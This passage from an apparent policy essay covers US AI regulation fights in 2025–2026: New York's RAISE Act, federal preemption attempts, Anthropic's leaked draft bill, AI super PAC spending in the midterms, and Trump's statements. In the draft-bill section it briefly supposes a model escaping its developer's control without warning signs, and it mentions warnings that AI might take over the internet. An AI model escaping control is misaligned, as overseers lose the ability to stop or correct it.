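New York also began with a strict bill and ended with a mild law. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The amended law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat offenders. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

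### Attempts to override the states

Many AI companies would prefer a single national law to fifty state laws, and some would be happy with no law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed this provision from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Amodei had opposed the ban, but most of the opposition came from people with little interest in catastrophic risk. Governors and attorneys general of both parties wanted to keep their powers, and other opponents wanted to protect children from chatbots or musicians from imitation. Defending state laws did far more than the 2023 call for a pause to unite safety advocates with people who worry about present harms.

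President Trump tried to do the same by executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. California had the most to lose because it has passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

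An executive order can't repeal a state law, though Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that since the order, the privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite it.

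In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a national AI framework in exchange for overriding state AI laws for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes it as an "all-hands-on-deck" approach. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the override would cover laws on AI development. That would include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but perhaps not laws on how people use AI. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no override, and California's law was still in force.

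### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, developers would hire independent evaluators who had registered with the Commerce Department but didn't need a licence. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

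California's SB 53 uses the same two figures to define the dangers that companies must assess and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may intervene. The word "imminent" is an even greater obstacle to intervention, because a model that could escape its developer's control might show no clear warning signs.

Safety advocates were furious about the draft. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that it was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Earlier that year, the government had used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, then lifted the controls after the company added safeguards.

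The draft would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put proposals the company had promoted for months into legal language and left out some newer ideas, including Amodei's on slowing development. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

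Mowshowitz is right about how people negotiate, since lawmakers rarely give a company stricter rules than it requests. Amodei was publicly warning that AI might soon take over the internet while his company was privately proposing a law that would seldom have let the government stop a model. The criticism seems to have had some effect, since the proposals Amodei published in November left more room for state laws.

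### The rival political funds

Both sides also tried to influence who would write the laws, mainly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna were among its other largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group also set out to punish lawmakers who promoted state rules. Public First supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei personally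 gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation.

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The first total is larger partly because it includes groups that don't have to disclose their donors, and partly because some of the money was still unspent. The $187 million that Nieman Lab reported in November is a separate count of what campaigns spent promoting advertisements made with AI, whatever their subject.

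Some of the clearest contests were these:

| Race | Spending by AI funds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1m against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |
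| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |

The last three rows come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, which gives a lower figure for South Carolina, about $4.1 million.

The attack on Bores was a warning to any state legislator considering a similar law. It defeated him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher rejected both companies and promised to regulate them, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

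Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change to a backlash from voters of both parties. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). The rest went to primaries and safe seats. A fund that supports candidates who are certain to win can later claim a high success rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the cryptocurrency industry's use of this tactic.

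Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost. This doesn't prove that AI money hurt them, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere and won both houses of Congress. Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Local votes on data centres are better evidence of public feeling than these races. Stan reports that voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people can object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, so the votes are weak evidence of their views on losing control of AI.

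### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

To pass an AI safety law, the new Congress will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

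In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

He became more willing to talk about the danger. He may accept measures that his own administration controls, such as the task force and the instruction to developers to hire auditors, but not laws that would bind companies whatever the president wanted. That would help reconcile his statements, but it would leave little room for a strong federal law before 2029.

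### Has the state settled it?

In California and New York, the old order returned with adjustments. The leading companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, but the law makes them explain their decisions and keep to them. Because companies now face fines, this could be called a settlement imposed by the state, although the largest developers had already adopted most of its terms. Both governors also insisted on removing or avoiding provisions that would have taken decisions away from these developers.

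The country as a whole has no settlement yet. The companies are spending heavily to change the rules, which suggests that they don't consider the matter closed, even though federal inaction could be seen as a settlement that suits them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible.

This fight supports only a weak form of Fligstein and McAdam's claim about the state. Only a government could have made safety frameworks compulsory, and two governors did protect incumbents from stricter rules. But the 99–1 vote went against some of the richest companies in the world, and the president has been unable to stop the states. The theory doesn't predict which parts of a state will prevail when they disagree.

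The companies may also act before Congress does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards authority that could open around the time the new Congress starts work. If Congress relied on the authority's standards, the federal government would be enforcing terms the incumbents wrote.
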